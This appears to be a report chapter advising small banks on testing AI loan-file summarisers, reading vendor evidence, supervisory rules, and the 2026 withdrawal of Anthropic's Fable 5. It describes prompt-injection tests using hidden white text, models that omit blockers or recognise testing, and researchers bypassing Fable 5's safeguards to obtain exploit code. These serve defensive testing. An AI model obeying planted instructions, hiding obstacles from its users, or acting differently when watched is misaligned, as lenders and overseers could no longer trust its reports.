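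Examiners will most likely expect banks to have prepared for the questions, but the questions will seldom be grounds for formal criticism. Some preparation is worthwhile, but a bank that answered all sixteen components for all three purchases would write 48 entries. At an hour each, they would take more than a week for someone who probably has other duties. A page on each product would cover most of what matters. The OCC also plans to update the framework regularly, which is another reason not to build a bank's whole AI policy around its headings.

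### What an examiner can still do

The OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule on supervisory criticism on August 27, 2026, and it took effect two days before the OCC published its framework. The rule directs examiners towards material financial risks and away from "process and documentation concerns", in the words of Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. An examiner can use the framework to find that a bank has no AI inventory, but under the rule the missing inventory will rarely justify a matter requiring attention.

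Examiners can issue a matter requiring attention if a practice could reasonably be expected to cause material harm under current or foreseeable conditions, or if a bank has actually violated a banking-related law. To call a practice unsafe or unsound, which can support a formal enforcement action, the agencies must show that material harm is likely, according to Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus*. Examiners can therefore step in before a problem is bad enough for enforcement.

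The bank's purchases would fare differently under these tests.

- **Staff assistant.** Clumsy or mistaken drafts would not come close to material harm. If employees paste in customer records without the safeguards that the binding security standards require, an examiner would have a much better case.
- **Loan-file summariser.** Suppose officers have stopped opening files and the product misses liens on four loans a year. A single $200,000 default may not be material, but defaults on all four would cost 20% of the bank's annual profit. An examiner might not be able to show that this is likely, but could argue that it is reasonably foreseeable in a recession.
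- **Customer chatbot.** If it misquotes the overdraft fee, the bank's finances are safe. The examiner would have to show that the answers broke the law against deceptive statements, and that the law counts as banking-related.

The chatbot may therefore give an examiner the most direct basis for formal criticism, even though it threatens the bank's finances least. An examiner can use that basis only after a violation has happened, whereas the financial test allows action on a foreseeable loss.

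Customers may also find it harder to get their money back. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the new standards limit supervisory lookbacks, in which a bank searches its past records for errors. A lookback at the chatbot would mean searching old transcripts for everyone who had seen the wrong fee. The bank could still do this voluntarily if the core provider had kept the transcripts.

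Examiners can still ask questions and give informal advice under these thresholds, and for a bank with no AI specialist that advice may be the most useful part of the visit. The rule binds only the two agencies that adopted it. State examiners follow their own agencies' policies on criticism, and the Federal Reserve did not join the rule. A state bank supervised by the FDIC could therefore hear the same concern about its chatbot from a state examiner and an FDIC examiner, but the new federal limits would apply only to the FDIC examiner.

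### The objection from the Senate

In October, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to drop limits on examiners, of which the August rule is the clearest example. The objection was mainly about threats such as cyberattacks. The rule's lower threshold for matters requiring attention partly addresses it, because an examiner does not have to wait for an attack before issuing one. For example, if a bank let an AI agent release payments without any cap, an examiner could reasonably foresee a serious loss.

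The objection is stronger where the danger is hard to measure. A bank's past losses provide little information about an attack that has never happened, or about a summariser whose mistakes nobody has looked for. The early evidence in such cases is mostly about process, such as whether anyone tested the product, restricted its access or kept a record of errors. A rule that steers examiners away from process and documentation gives that evidence less weight. Examiners need it more for AI products than for credit scores, because loan defaults eventually reveal a bad score.

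The agencies can fairly reply that criticizing paperwork can consume a small bank's time without making it safer, as annual validation did for years at banks with simple models. But a missing test is a different failing from a missing policy document. If a bank has never compared a digest with the loan file behind it, an examiner has good reason to worry about the loans, even if every form is in order. Whether that worry can support a formal criticism will depend on how strictly the OCC and the FDIC read "could reasonably be expected" in a rule that has been in force only since November 2.

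## What a bank without AI specialists can check for itself

Checking a summary against its loan file takes more knowledge of banking than of AI. Four employees of the example bank could test the loan-file summariser in purchase (b): a loan officer, the analyst who re-examines finished loans, the compliance officer and whoever looks after the computers. They know which details of a loan file are dangerous to leave out of a summary, and an outside AI specialist may not. They are more likely to make mistakes when reading a vendor's certificates or deciding how much a test proves if it turns up no problems.

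### The permitted use and the worst mistakes

The team should start by writing down what the summariser is for, which is also the first component of the OCC's framework for examiners. They might limit its use to business loans of up to $500,000, bar it from recommending whether to approve or decline a loan, and require officers to upload files only through the bank's own account.

The rule about accounts addresses a mistake that at least one bank employee has already made. Pape (2026), in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*, reported that the employee had uploaded customer data to an unauthorised AI app. The bank says it reached the app's vendor before a model could train on the data.

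A narrow permitted use also keeps the test small. If the bank wants summaries of farm loans, the test has to include farm loans. Until it does, officers should read those files themselves.

The loan officer and the analyst can then list the worst plausible mistakes in an afternoon, starting with loans that went bad.

| Mistake in the digest | Why it matters | How an employee can test for it |
|---|---|---|
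| It omits a lien | The collateral is worth less to the bank than the officer thinks | Use old files with a known second lien |
| It counts a guarantor's income as the borrower's | The borrower looks better able to repay | Use files that involve relatives or companies with similar names |
| It skips an unreadable page without a warning | The officer assumes that the digest covers the whole file | Replace a page with a blurred scan |
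| It follows an instruction hidden in a borrower's document | A dishonest borrower gets a flattering digest | Add a line of white text asking for a favourable description |
| It dwells on the borrower's age or marital status | Fair-lending law limits how lenders may use such facts | Search the digests for them |

Even the newest models may fail to report an unreadable page. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. Instructions hidden in a document, which security specialists call prompt injection, are also worth testing for, because borrowers supply many of the documents and have a motive to tamper with them.

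The team should agree on which mistakes are serious before anyone sees a result. A workable definition is any mistake that could change the loan decision, the interest rate or the collateral the bank asks for. Without a definition, people who like the product will tend to excuse its errors one at a time.

### What the vendor's documents are evidence of

When the bank asks for evidence, the software firm will probably send certificates. Some may have been issued to the firm's model vendor or cloud host, so the team should check whose name is on each one. The Federal Reserve's 2024 guide for community banks suggests using auditors' reports and industry certifications to assess a vendor's operational risk management and internal controls. They are useful for that, but they don't show how good the product is.

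In a SOC 2 report, an auditor assesses a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months, so it is more useful. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity". The compliance officer can learn most of what matters from the dates, the list of products in scope, the exceptions the auditor found, and the controls that customers have to run themselves. Even if the report covers processing integrity, the auditor almost certainly did not compare digests with loan files.

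ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate means an outside body has found policies, assigned responsibilities and a process for assessing AI risks. The standard does not set a minimum accuracy for products. Two firms that follow their own processes could both be certified even if one's summariser misses a lien in one file in 1,000 and the other's in one file in 20. But a certified firm should have records of its testing, and the bank can ask to see them.

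Model vendors write their own system cards. Much of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers whether the model could help someone with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and whether it could speed up AI development. These subjects have little to do with loan files. The section most relevant to the summariser, "Blocker Deception", covers models that leave out what stopped them from finishing a task. OpenAI also reported more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being tested. This weakens test evidence because a model may behave differently in ordinary use.

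A system card describes only the model, but the bank is buying a product that also includes the software firm's instructions to the model and its software for reading scanned pages. If that software misreads a faint 8 as a 3, a better model won't necessarily correct the error. The card's figures can also change after publication. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI had revised some of Astra's published results after its launch. The compliance officer should therefore save a dated copy of any card the bank relies on.

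### What a public benchmark shows

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which a tester scores many models in the same way. It helps a buyer compare models if the tasks resemble the buyer's own. One of the benchmarks most relevant to banks measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues, introduced the test, which covers business, law, health and other fields. A model loses marks for a wrong answer but not for declining to answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, the testing firm calculates what it calls the hallucination rate as follows:

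guess rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Leading models' rates differed widely in late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 11% and its Gemini 4 Argon 4%.

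The guess rate counts only the questions a model does not get right, so these figures do not mean that more than half of Astra's answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. With a guess rate of 59%, the first gets 236 of the other 400 wrong. With a rate of 4%, the second gets 16 wrong and mostly admits that it does not know.

Wrong guesses can leave a model with a lower net score even if it gives the most correct answers. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct answers in the current edition, 68%, but it gave more wrong answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, so its net score was 46 compared with Gemini's 54.

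Artificial Analysis checked whether models do well on its public questions because they have memorised them, as a bank might suspect of any public test. It compared scores on those questions with scores on questions it keeps private. Across 86 models, the average difference was 0.2 points, so memorisation does not seem to have distorted this benchmark much.

The benchmark's main weakness for the bank is that it tests recall without a document to consult, whereas the summariser has the loan file. A model that guesses the date of a court case could still copy a lien correctly from a title report. The guess rate matters more when the file lacks something the digest is supposed to contain, such as proof of insurance, because a model inclined to guess might make up a plausible insurer. To check for this, the bank should remove the insurance certificate from a few test files and see whether the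 digest still names an insurer.

Other benchmarks come closer to purchase (b). The firm runs one, GDP.pdf, on long professional documents, and another on legal work from the AI company Harvey. Graders in the legal test compare each piece of work with its source documents and give no credit if it contains any material invention, even if it meets every other criterion. The bank could apply the same rule and fail any digest that contains an invented loan term, however well it covers the rest of the file.

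A benchmark can at most help the bank choose which products to test. The software firm's own test results would be better evidence if the firm will say how many files it used, what kinds of loans they covered, who decided the right answers, and which version of the model it tested. The lack of such results is also informative if the firm has already sold the product to banks.

### A test on 300 old files

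The bank can test the product on loans it has already made. It has the officer's original credit memo and the lien search results for these loans, which give it much of the information it needs to check the product's answers. The example bank makes about 200 loans a year that would go through the summariser, so 300 files amount to about a year and a half of lending.

Because these files contain real customers' records, the data protection terms have to be in place before the first upload, even for a free trial. The team should upload the files exactly as loan officers would, because pasting in the text can produce different results.

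It makes sense to begin with 30 files chosen at random. If the product makes a serious mistake in 10% of files, there is a 96% chance of seeing at least one in the first 30:

1 − 0.90³⁰ ≈ 0.96

Checking 30 files at five minutes each takes two and a half hours. This will expose most bad products but may miss a mediocre one. If the product makes a serious mistake in 2% of files, the bank has only a 45% chance of seeing at least one such mistake in 30 files.

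If the product passes, the team can go on to 300 files, which takes 25 staff hours at five minutes each. Five minutes is enough to check the liens, income and debts against an answer sheet but not to reread the whole file, so the team learns little about mistakes elsewhere in the digest.

Suppose the team finds no serious mistakes in 300 files. The true rate could still be about 1%. To see why, let p be the share of all files in which the product makes a serious mistake. The chance of 300 clean files in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

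(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

At that rate, the example bank would get about two bad digests a year. Dividing 3 by the number of files checked gives roughly the highest rate that is still plausible when none of them are bad, so after a clean run of 30 files the rate could still be almost 10%.

Suppose instead that the team finds six serious mistakes. The observed rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. For the example bank's 200 loans a year, that means between one and nine bad digests a year. A larger lender with 2,000 files a month could expect roughly 15 to 86 bad digests a month. The bank should plan for the upper figure because that many mistakes would do the most harm.

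These calculations treat the test files as a random sample of the files that officers will upload later. Three things can undermine this.

- **Few chances to fail.** If only 100 of the 300 files contain a second lien, the product had only 100 chances to miss one. Even with no misses, it could be missing about 3% of second liens.
- **Altered files.** The blurred scans and hidden instructions show how the product fails, but they are much harder than ordinary files. The team should count them separately.
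- **Inconsistent marking.** The analyst and the loan officer should both mark the same 30 digests without conferring. If they disagree about which mistakes are serious, the definition needs work before anyone trusts the error rate.

The team also needs a baseline for the result, and it can use the old credit memos it already has open. If the officers' memos missed something serious in 3% of the same files, a product that does so in 2% might be an improvement. The comparison is slightly unfair to the product if the team took its answer sheet from those memos, because an officer's mistake would then be counted as the right answer. Someone has to check the original document wherever the digest and the memo disagree.

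### How well people catch a model's mistakes

If the product makes a serious mistake in 2% of files, the bank's losses depend on how often loan officers notice it. Experiments in other professions suggest they may notice less often than managers expect.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all levels of experience rated 80% to 82% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

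A loan officer's task is easier in one respect, because anyone who opens the title report can see whether it lists a lien, while rating a mammogram takes judgment. But the experiment shows that a suggestion can strongly influence trained people who have the original evidence in front of them, and a loan officer may not even have the file open.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave management consultants a task closer to lending, which was to advise a company on its brands using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed the right answer. The researchers designed the task so that the AI model GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants gave the right answer, compared with 70% of those who had AI and 60% of those who also received training in how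 to use it.

A current model might well solve that task, so the figures are not a reliable measure of how often AI misleads people today. Still, they are some evidence that a training session on writing good prompts can't replace reading the notes.

As products improve, officers will also get less practice at finding mistakes. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff later found that people missed far fewer rare items if they could correct a hasty answer. A loan officer can correct one until the loan closes, which is a reason to allow some time between the digest and the decision.

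These results suggest that the officer should write down the liens, income and debts from the original documents before opening the digest to compare. An officer who reads the digest first already has a suggested answer. The software firm can help by printing a page reference next to each fact, so that the officer can spot a wrong figure quickly. The officer still has to open the title report, because page references don't help with a lien that the digest omits.

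The bank can measure how well its own review works. Once or twice a month, the analyst could alter a fact in a digest before the officer sees it, then correct it before anyone decides on the loan. If officers catch 15 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 51% and 91%. That range is wide, but it is enough to distinguish officers who check the digests from those who approve them without checking. With 200 loans a year and a 2% error rate, the product makes four serious mistakes a year, of which officers would miss one if they catch 75% and three if they catch 25%.

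The bank should tell the officers that it plants errors, but not when. Otherwise the first planted error they find will look like a trap, and they may become less willing to report their own mistakes.

### Limiting the product and watching it

Mistakes are still possible after a good test result, so the bank should limit the losses they can cause. For the first three months, it could use digests only for renewals, where the officer already knows the borrower. The $500,000 cap in the permitted use also limits potential losses.

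Monitoring at a small bank has to be simple because the bank has so little data. The example bank produces about 17 digests a month. Officers can log every serious mistake they find, with the date and, if the software firm reveals it, the model version. The bank can then adopt a rule, such as stopping use of the product if officers find two serious mistakes in the same month.

If the product's true error rate is 2% and officers catch every mistake, that rule will stop it by chance in about 4.5% of months, or roughly once in two years. If the rate jumps to 10%, the rule has about a 52% chance of stopping it each month, so it is good at catching a product that has broken badly. The rule works less well if officers miss mistakes, which is another reason to plant a few.

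Smaller changes are much harder to see. Suppose the software firm moves to a new model and the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a bank that tests each version on a separate sample needs about 1,140 files per version. The formula is:

n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.03 × 0.97) + 0.84 √(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96)]² ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,140

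Here 0.03 is the average of the two error rates, and the final 0.02 is the difference between them. The 1.96 comes from the chosen risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the chosen chance of detection. Checking 1,140 files takes 95 staff hours, and the example bank needs almost six years to make that many loans.

Testing both versions on the same files reduces the number of files needed. In the most favourable case, where the new version repeats all the old mistakes and only adds to them, about 400 files would be enough. An update usually fixes some mistakes and introduces others, so the bank would need more. It would also have to repeat the test at each update, which few small banks will do.

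A bank still needs to retest when its vendor changes models. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on a broad index of ability, but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software code, because it was more likely to omit key facts. A software firm could reasonably adopt such a model as an upgrade and give its bank customers digests with more gaps. The coding result might not carry over to loan files, but omissions are the faults a loan officer is least likely to notice.

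A more realistic plan is to keep 50 difficult files with an answer sheet and run them after every update, which takes a little over four hours. If an update introduces a new fault that affects 5% of such files, the fault has a 92% chance of appearing at least once. The bank needs to know when an update happens, so it should ask for notice in its contract with the software firm and run the files every quarter in case no notice comes.

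### The Treasury's framework

On February 19, 2026, the U.S. Treasury released a nonbinding framework that banks can use for this work, along with a glossary of AI terms. *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* describes the framework as suitable for institutions of varying size. The framework adapts a general AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency.

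The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, published the framework with contributions from more than 100 financial organisations. These included community banks and credit unions, according to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) reports that ICBA, the community bankers' group, took part throughout the drafting. The bank can download everything for free.

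A bank first completes a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption. The stage determines how many of the framework's 230 control objectives apply. A control objective is a short statement of something the organisation should do, such as having a policy on acceptable use.

| Stage | Typical use of AI | Control objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | No part in critical functions or business decisions | 21 |
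| Minimal | Non-critical tasks, with no sensitive data and no outside users | 126 |
| Evolving | AI drives some outcomes, but not critical decisions | 193 |
| Embedded | Autonomous decisions in critical functions | 230 |

The questionnaire covers six subjects, including business impact, third-party AI and data sensitivity. The bank starts with the statements for the most advanced stage and works down. It stops at the first stage where any of the six statements fits, so a single product can determine the stage for the whole bank.

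If the example bank used only the staff assistant and banned employees from pasting in customer records, it would probably count as Minimal. The summariser reads tax returns and the chatbot talks to customers, so adding either one would probably move the bank to Evolving, which has 67 more objectives, for a total of 193. At an hour per objective, one employee would need almost five weeks, and most objectives would take longer than an hour to carry out properly.

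FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026) works through a similar case, a cautious bank with a customer chatbot and ChatGPT for all its employees. FTI, which sells help with this kind of work, leans towards the higher stage because a bank that underestimates its use of AI may leave out controls it needs. That is reasonable advice for a bank with a risk department. At a bank with 60 employees, overestimating also has a drawback, because hours spent documenting minor objectives leave less time for checking liens.

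The reference guide gives five example controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, for a total of 1,150 controls and 920 pieces of evidence. It runs to more than 400 pages, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, but there is a separate quick-start guide for organisations at an early stage. KPMG notes that users need a baseline understanding of both AI and risk management, which the example bank has only in part.

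A small bank can still get good use from the framework if it treats the objectives as a menu. FTI Consulting picks out those that matter most in its example, and they suit the summariser well:

- an inventory of AI, including features inside purchased products and tools that staff use without permission;
- a policy on acceptable use;
- rules on how long the vendor keeps data;
- evaluation and selection of the vendor, with a record of its AI risks;
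- service levels in the vendor's contract;
- rules on how people supervise the AI;
- monitoring of performance after the bank starts using the product;
- a plan for incidents.

The bank has to complete the inventory first, since it cannot answer the questionnaire without knowing where it uses AI. The permitted-use note, the test record and the error log would then cover a good part of the list. The bank would still have to decide how many loan files to test and which mistakes count as serious, because the framework's guidance is deliberately general and written for every kind of financial firm.

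Some questions the framework encourages banks to ask are less useful for this purchase. An ICBA official told Kuehner-Hebert that banks should ask vendors how they trained a model, which data they used and how old the data is. The software firm probably cannot answer. The age of the data also matters much less for a summariser that takes its facts from the file than for a chatbot that answers questions about current law.

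The law firm ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) predicts that the framework will influence examinations and contract negotiations even where no regulator adopts it. But its example controls are not guaranteed to satisfy an examiner. The framework also draws on SR 11-7, which the banking agencies rescinded two months after the framework's release, so a bank should not assume that every reference in it is current.

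According to ZwillGen, the most common failure in managing AI is being unable to show who decided what, on what basis and after what testing. The example bank could avoid this with a few pages on the summariser, as long as they include the test results and the reasons for the limits it chose.

### Who can check what

Ordinary employees can do the following well:

- decide what the product is for and which mistakes would be serious;
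- read a SOC 2 report for its dates, scope and exceptions;
- compare digests with original documents, and work out an error rate from the results;
- plant errors to see whether officers really check;
- stop using the product when it fails a rule they set in advance.

They could do the following with a consultant, or by sharing the work with other banks:

- test thousands of files, which it takes to rule out an error rate above one in 1,000;
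- compare two versions of a model closely enough to detect a modest decline;
- attack the product with a wide range of hidden instructions;
- test whether digests describe similar borrowers differently according to race or sex;
- judge whether a software firm's own tests were sound.

No customer can do the following from outside, however much it spends:

- see everything that went into the model's training;
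- establish why the model left out a particular lien;
- prove that a serious mistake will never happen;
- confirm that the vendor has changed nothing since the last test;
- rerun an old digest on a version that the vendor has retired.

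## The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic switched them off for every customer because of an order from the US government. They returned on July 1. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. A small bank would therefore have lost only Fable 5.

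### The order

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and offers the company's models through its cloud business, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon reported this to officials on the evening of June 11. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source at Anthropic, that the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down.

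The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a named company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. Anthropic now needed a licence to let any foreign national use the models, even inside the United States. The order did not bar Americans from using them, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The example bank would have lost access to Fable 5 even if all 60 of its employees were US citizens.

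The two sides disagreed about whether the order was justified, but customers lost access to the model either way. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*.

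The government could force another withdrawal. The one in June was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), also published in Lawfare, described the result as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. An official told Axios that anything at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. The risk therefore seems greatest for the newest and most capable models. A small bank can avoid much of it by choosing a model that has been on sale for several months, which will probably summarise a loan file well enough.

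### What customers were told and offered

Customers had almost no notice. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status page, records the announcement at 8:50 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Paying businesses and free users lost access at the same time, according to The State of AI. Sessions in progress failed, and new requests went to a weaker model.

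Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, previously its main model for demanding work. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, told customers they could keep using the other models "in full confidence". Even an available substitute may do a particular job badly, however. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a software project that its writer had to stop because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were "much less accurate" on it. One person's programming project is weak evidence about loan files, but it shows that a customer can't assume the vendor's own substitute will work.

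No bank appears to have publicly described any effect of the withdrawal on its operations. American Banker named JPMorganChase as a member of the group testing Mythos but did not report any disruption there. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives had asked the government to lift the ban, but none of the companies it named were banks. JPMorgan removed Claude from the tools approved for its Hong Kong staff that month, but ChatAI's *JPMorgan Removes Anthropic’s Claude AI From Approved Tools in Hong Kong* (2026), citing the Financial Times, attributed the removal to wording in the bank's licence agreement.

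The silence is unsurprising, because few banks could have come to depend on a model in three days and banks rarely publicise technology problems. The withdrawal is more useful for working out what would have happened to a bank that did depend on the model.

### How the guidance would have helped

Suppose the software firm behind purchase (b), the loan-file summariser, had built it on Fable 5. A bank or software firm that did the due diligence suggested in the 2023 third-party guidance would have found that Anthropic was solvent and its computers worked. It might also have seen news that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after an earlier dispute, as American Banker recalled. The label was a sign of bad relations with the government, but it had not stopped Anthropic from selling to banks.

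The advice on termination does not quite fit either, because Anthropic's agreements stayed in force and it wanted to keep supplying the model. Its standard terms exclude liability for losses when it suspends access, so the software firm probably had no claim against it.

The most useful advice in both the 2011 and the 2023 guidance is to plan for losing the product. The example bank would have needed digests for roughly 10 loans in the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. If a digest saves an officer two hours, reading those files without digests would have taken 20 extra hours. A lender with 2,000 files a month would have needed about 2,500 extra hours, the full-time work of some 25 people over the same period. Small banks can cover such a gap more easily, provided their officers can still read a file unaided.

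The disruption test in the September 2026 proposal suits this event well. The bank could reasonably conclude that losing the summariser for three weeks would be a nuisance. But the agencies would drop the termination stage, so a bank would have less prompting to write an exit plan.

For purchase (c), the customer chatbot, a model substitution could be harder to notice than an outage. If the core provider's software had switched to a weaker model within minutes, the chatbot would have kept answering. The disruption would have been much shorter than the four hours that can trigger a notice under the 2021 incident rule, and the bank might never have learned that a different model was quoting its fees.

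### Replacing the model behind the summariser

The summariser sends each loan file to a named model. A programmer at the software firm can often replace that name with another model's in a few minutes, but most of the work comes afterwards.

The software firm first has to check the new model's contract terms. If it moves to another vendor, it must agree terms with that vendor on data, subcontractors and liability, and the bank has to decide whether borrowers' tax returns may go to a new company. Terms can also differ between models from the same vendor. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, a policy change it described as having real drawbacks. A bank that had approved an older Claude model on the understanding that Anthropic kept no data would have had to reconsider that approval before moving to Fable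 5.

The firm then has to rewrite its instructions, which it will have adjusted by trial and error to suit the old model. When told to "list all material liens", the old model might have produced a complete list, while the new one leaves out small liens because it interprets "material" more strictly. The firm may also need to change how it divides long files or sends scanned pages.

Next, the bank has to repeat its 25-hour test on 300 old loan files. The test takes more hours of work than reading the loans by hand for 19 days. It saves time only if the withdrawal lasts longer than about 24 days, and nobody knew on June 12 how long this one would last. The bank could sensibly have started by reading loans by hand, then begun testing a substitute in the second week if there was still no date for the model's return.

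Finally, loan officers have to learn how the new model fails. If the old one tended to miss second liens, officers will be good at looking for them. The new one might find every lien but confuse a guarantor's income with the borrower's. Officers guided by the bank's log of past errors would then focus on the wrong part of the digest.

Replacing a conventional supplier, such as a payroll processor, takes longer than replacing a model, but the result is easier to check. The bank may spend months negotiating a contract and moving employee records. It can then run the old and new systems side by side for a month and compare 60 payslips to the cent. Any difference means one system is wrong. Two summaries of the same loan file can differ in every sentence and both be correct, so someone has to check them against the file. On June 12, the old model became unavailable before customers could run it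 beside a new one. A bank that had saved the old model's summaries could at least have compared them with the substitute's.

The return of Fable 5 created more work. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it would notify users when this happened, but a loan officer would see the notice only if the software firm passed it on. Otherwise, the summariser could produce digests from two models without the officer knowing which model had written each one.

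Loan files seldom resemble hacking, so the filter might rarely have affected them. Still, a lawyer writing in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* had already seen the model balk at ordinary questions about pharmaceutical patents, and found it "even touchier than before" after it was restored. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users thought the model's performance had declined. Though anecdotal, these reports are reason enough to test the restored model before going back to it. A bank that had already tested a substitute might do better to keep using it.

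### Ordinary retirements

Vendors also withdraw models on a schedule, which will affect far more banks than government orders do. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to the model fail after the retirement date, and Anthropic advises customers to test replacements well before then.

Cloud hosts set their own dates for retiring models. For models launched on Amazon Bedrock since September 7, 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives six months' notice in most cases and 45 days in the rest. AWS's policy for earlier models, also called *Model lifecycle*, keeps each one available for at least 12 months before its end date. In October 2025, for example, AWS told users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to move to a newer model before April 28, 2026 (*Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*).

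These schedules do not protect against an order like the one in June. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists an end date no sooner than June 9, 2027, and Google Cloud's *Claude Fable 5* gives a similar date, yet the model became unavailable three days after its launch. A model can also remain available when it is no longer current. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* already labels the model as legacy and directs users to a successor.

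A small bank can test a replacement in sixty days, but it may not get the full sixty. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own service, and tells those who use a cloud platform to check the dates themselves. For the summariser, the software firm receives the notice in either case. If the firm takes 45 days to choose a new model and rewrite its instructions, the bank has 15 days left to test the result. The bank's contract should therefore require the firm to pass on a retirement notice within a few days and to supply a test version at least a month before the change. A firm that sells mainly to banks has good reason to agree, since its customers need the same thing.

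### Many banks, few models

A newsletter from the law firm Steptoe drew the "obvious lesson" that nothing critical should depend on a single tool or model. Buying Fable 5 from a different cloud company would not have helped, because Anthropic had AWS revoke it in every region, and Microsoft's services lost it too. A rival's newest model might not have helped either, since the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW. An older model from another vendor, running on another company's cloud, would have been a better backup. The bank would still have to test that model and keep its instructions up to date, and for 200 loans a year, reading by hand is cheaper.

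These precautions protect one bank, but many banks could still lose the same model at once. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the 10 largest Fortune 500 banks use Claude, though this does not show how heavily each bank relies on it. Barclays, a British bank, runs 120,000 client emails a day through Claude. Dependence is harder to measure at smaller institutions because they often get their models through software firms and a few core providers.

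Suppose 1,000 small banks each use a vendor with a 1% chance of stopping service for a month in any given year. If they use 1,000 different vendors whose failures are unrelated, about 10 banks lose their model in a typical year. If they all share one vendor, they all lose it at once in about one year out of 100. Each bank faces a 1% risk in both cases, so careful due diligence would produce the same result. A single bank's file would not show that the other 999 had chosen the same vendor, and one bank switching vendors would leave the shared risk almost unchanged. If the banks had also chosen the same backup, they might overload it by all switching at once.

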